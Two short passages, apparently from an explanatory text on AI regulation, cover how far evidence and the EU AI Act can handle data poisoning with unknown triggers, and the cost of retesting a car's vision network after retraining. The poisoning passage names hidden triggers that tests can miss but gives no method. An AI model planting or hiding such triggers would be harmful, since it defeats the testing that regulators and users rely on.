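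Evidence about poisoning is even weaker. Tests can miss stronger attacks and unknown triggers, and Hu and Duan's impossibility theorem rules out a general guarantee for a common family of learning methods. The AI Act makes some allowance for these limits by requiring measures that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider can comply without proving its system immune. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage better benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

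Even offline, retraining a network for fog may make it worse at recognising pedestrians on clear nights. Under the UN regulation, the carmaker has to judge what an update affects, and it can find out only by testing those conditions again. For failures as rare as one in 10,000, each new version would need another 30,000 or so scenes without a mistake.
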